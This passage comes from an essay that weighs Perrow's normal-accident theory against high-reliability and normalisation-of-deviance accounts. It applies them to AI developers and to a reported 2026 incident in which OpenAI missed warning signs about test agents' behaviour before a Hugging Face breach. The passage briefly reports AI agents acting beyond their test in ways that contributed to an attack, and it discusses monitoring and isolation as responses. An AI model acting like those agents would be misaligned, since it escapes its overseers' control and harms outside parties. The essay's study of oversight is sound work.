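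Critics doubt that aircraft carriers disprove Perrow's theory. In peacetime, when the researchers visited, a carrier could delay or divert aircraft, so Leveson and colleagues consider it loosely coupled. Its crew knew almost everything about their technology, which had changed slowly over 75 years, and had few goals that conflicted with safety. Dulac and colleagues add that landing on carriers has a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities. If these critics are right, carriers are not especially safe and are not the kind of system Perrow wrote about.

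The researchers also created a selection problem by choosing organisations with good records and then describing their habits. Organisations with bad records may have the same habits, and finding out would require comparing both groups.

AI developers differ from carriers on nearly every point that might explain the carriers' success. Their technology changes within months, nobody fully understands it, and they compete on speed. They can copy some of the carriers' habits, such as overlapping responsibilities and rewards for reporting mistakes. These would have been useful in May, when one team at OpenAI knew something that others needed to know. But we can't tell from the carriers' record how much such habits would achieve in a company where the work is so poorly understood.

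### Is the theory too narrow, or too vague to be wrong?

Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that most recent major accidents were not caused by a mismatch between technology and organisation. SINTEF's account of a train collision at Åsta in Norway illustrates his point. A single mistake was enough to cause a disaster because the line lacked protection that engineers already knew how to build. It had no automatic system to stop a train, and traffic controllers had no effective way to warn the crew. A similar collision had happened in 1975, and several people had warned that it could happen again.

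Perrow would not have disagreed, since he thought system accidents were a small share of the total. Hopkins's objection limits how useful the theory is. A developer that blames every incident on complexity may neglect ordinary precautions, such as checking that a test is cut off from the internet.

The most serious criticism of Perrow's theory is that no evidence could count against it. Almost any accident looks like a combination of failures once investigators have listed everything that contributed to it. If no accident happens, a defender can say that system accidents are rare. Leveson and colleagues make the same criticism of both sides of the debate. One can read near misses with nuclear weapons as proof that the world was lucky or that the safeguards worked.

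People can test the theory if they choose the measurements in advance. A developer could record the slack for each serious fault and the share of faults that did harm before anyone understood them. If slack fell for two years and this share stayed the same, the first prediction would be wrong for that developer. If the share rose, the cause might still be chance or a change in the kinds of faults, so researchers would want to see the same result at several developers.

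Wolf's work on American oil refineries comes closest to this kind of test. He studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a link between their resources and their reliability. This fits Perrow's view that slack in staff, equipment and supplies gives people more room to deal with trouble. The refineries are also a better sample than a handful of famous disasters, because most of them presumably had no disaster.

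But the result isn't evidence for Perrow's theory in particular. High reliability researchers would also expect money to help, since it pays for training and extra staff. Richer companies may also own newer plants. Refineries all have similarly tightly coupled processes, so comparing them gives little evidence about what happens when coupling changes. Reliability also differs from safety, as Leveson and colleagues insist, because a plant can produce chemicals reliably while poisoning people nearby. No such study of AI is possible yet, since there are few frontier developers and they don't count incidents in the same way.

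### Do companies drift into accidents?

The missed warnings at OpenAI suggest another explanation. Organisations may have time to act and not use it, because they have come to accept the warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger disaster. Barkett and colleagues apply her idea to AI developers and describe four mechanisms:

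- **Production pressure** shifts the burden of proof, so that people who want to wait have to show that going ahead is dangerous.
- **False assurance** comes from earlier successes, as it did with Challenger's seals.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps information from the people who could act on it. Nobody has to hide anything, because the division of work is enough.
- **Weaker independent oversight** develops as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

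This can happen without bad intentions. Barkett and colleagues use Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, as their example of weak oversight. A program that could push the aircraft's nose down relied on a single sensor, and Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Barkett and colleagues also mention a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of such drift in all five industries.

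Barkett and colleagues also apply the idea of drift to Perrow's model case, Three Mile Island. In their reading, operators there had dealt informally with small anomalies for years, and their workarounds had become standard practice. They call this reading complementary to Perrow's, but the two lead to different priorities. Developers need more time between steps if coupling is the main cause, whereas if drift is, they need safety staff who can stop work and who don't report to the managers responsible for the schedule.

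Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unsafe at any AUC*, calling it a misconception that disasters such as Three Mile Island and Challenger were freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. In their view, people knew the risks beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons.

Their argument has its own weakness, because warnings are easier to see after a disaster. If a security team ignores 200 similar alerts in a year and one of them precedes a serious attack, investigators will find that the team ignored a warning, but they may not notice the 199 alerts it was right to ignore.

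The Hugging Face attack fits parts of both explanations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The gap between the team that saw the messages in May and the leaders who handled the outage in July is a clear case of structural secrecy. It is less clear that anyone had come to regard such behaviour as normal. The on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have seen many similar alerts that proved harmless, which would be drift, or they may not have understood the messages, which is what Perrow would expect in a complex system.

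### What evidence would separate the two?

The two explanations make different predictions about what investigators should find and which remedies should work.

| Question | If coupling is the main cause | If drift is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| What did staff know beforehand? | Scattered signs that nobody could yet interpret | Signs that people had recognised and explained away |
| How do responses to similar warnings change? | They need not change | They get weaker after each warning that leads to no harm |
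| What if managers add time but change nothing else? | Fewer faults spread | Little improves, because people go on accepting the signs |
| What if safety staff gain the power to stop work, on the same schedule? | Little improves for faults that nobody understands in time | Fewer accidents |

OpenAI's internal messages from May to July could answer the first question by showing who reported the agents' behaviour, who read the report and what reasons people gave for going on. Answering the second requires a complete record of alerts, including false alarms, because a single decision on 27 June is not good evidence of drift. If staff stopped tests after 60 per cent of serious alerts in January and after 20 per cent in June, and the alerts had not become less reliable, that would be good evidence.

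The last two questions call for a controlled experiment, and developers are not running one. Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI added monitoring, isolated its test environments, centralised its response to incidents and paused some training. Doing all of this at once makes sense for preventing another attack, but if OpenAI has fewer incidents next year, nobody will be able to tell which change was responsible. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new model to develop others. The wait would be more informative if the company recorded what staff found during those days and whether they could have found it sooner.
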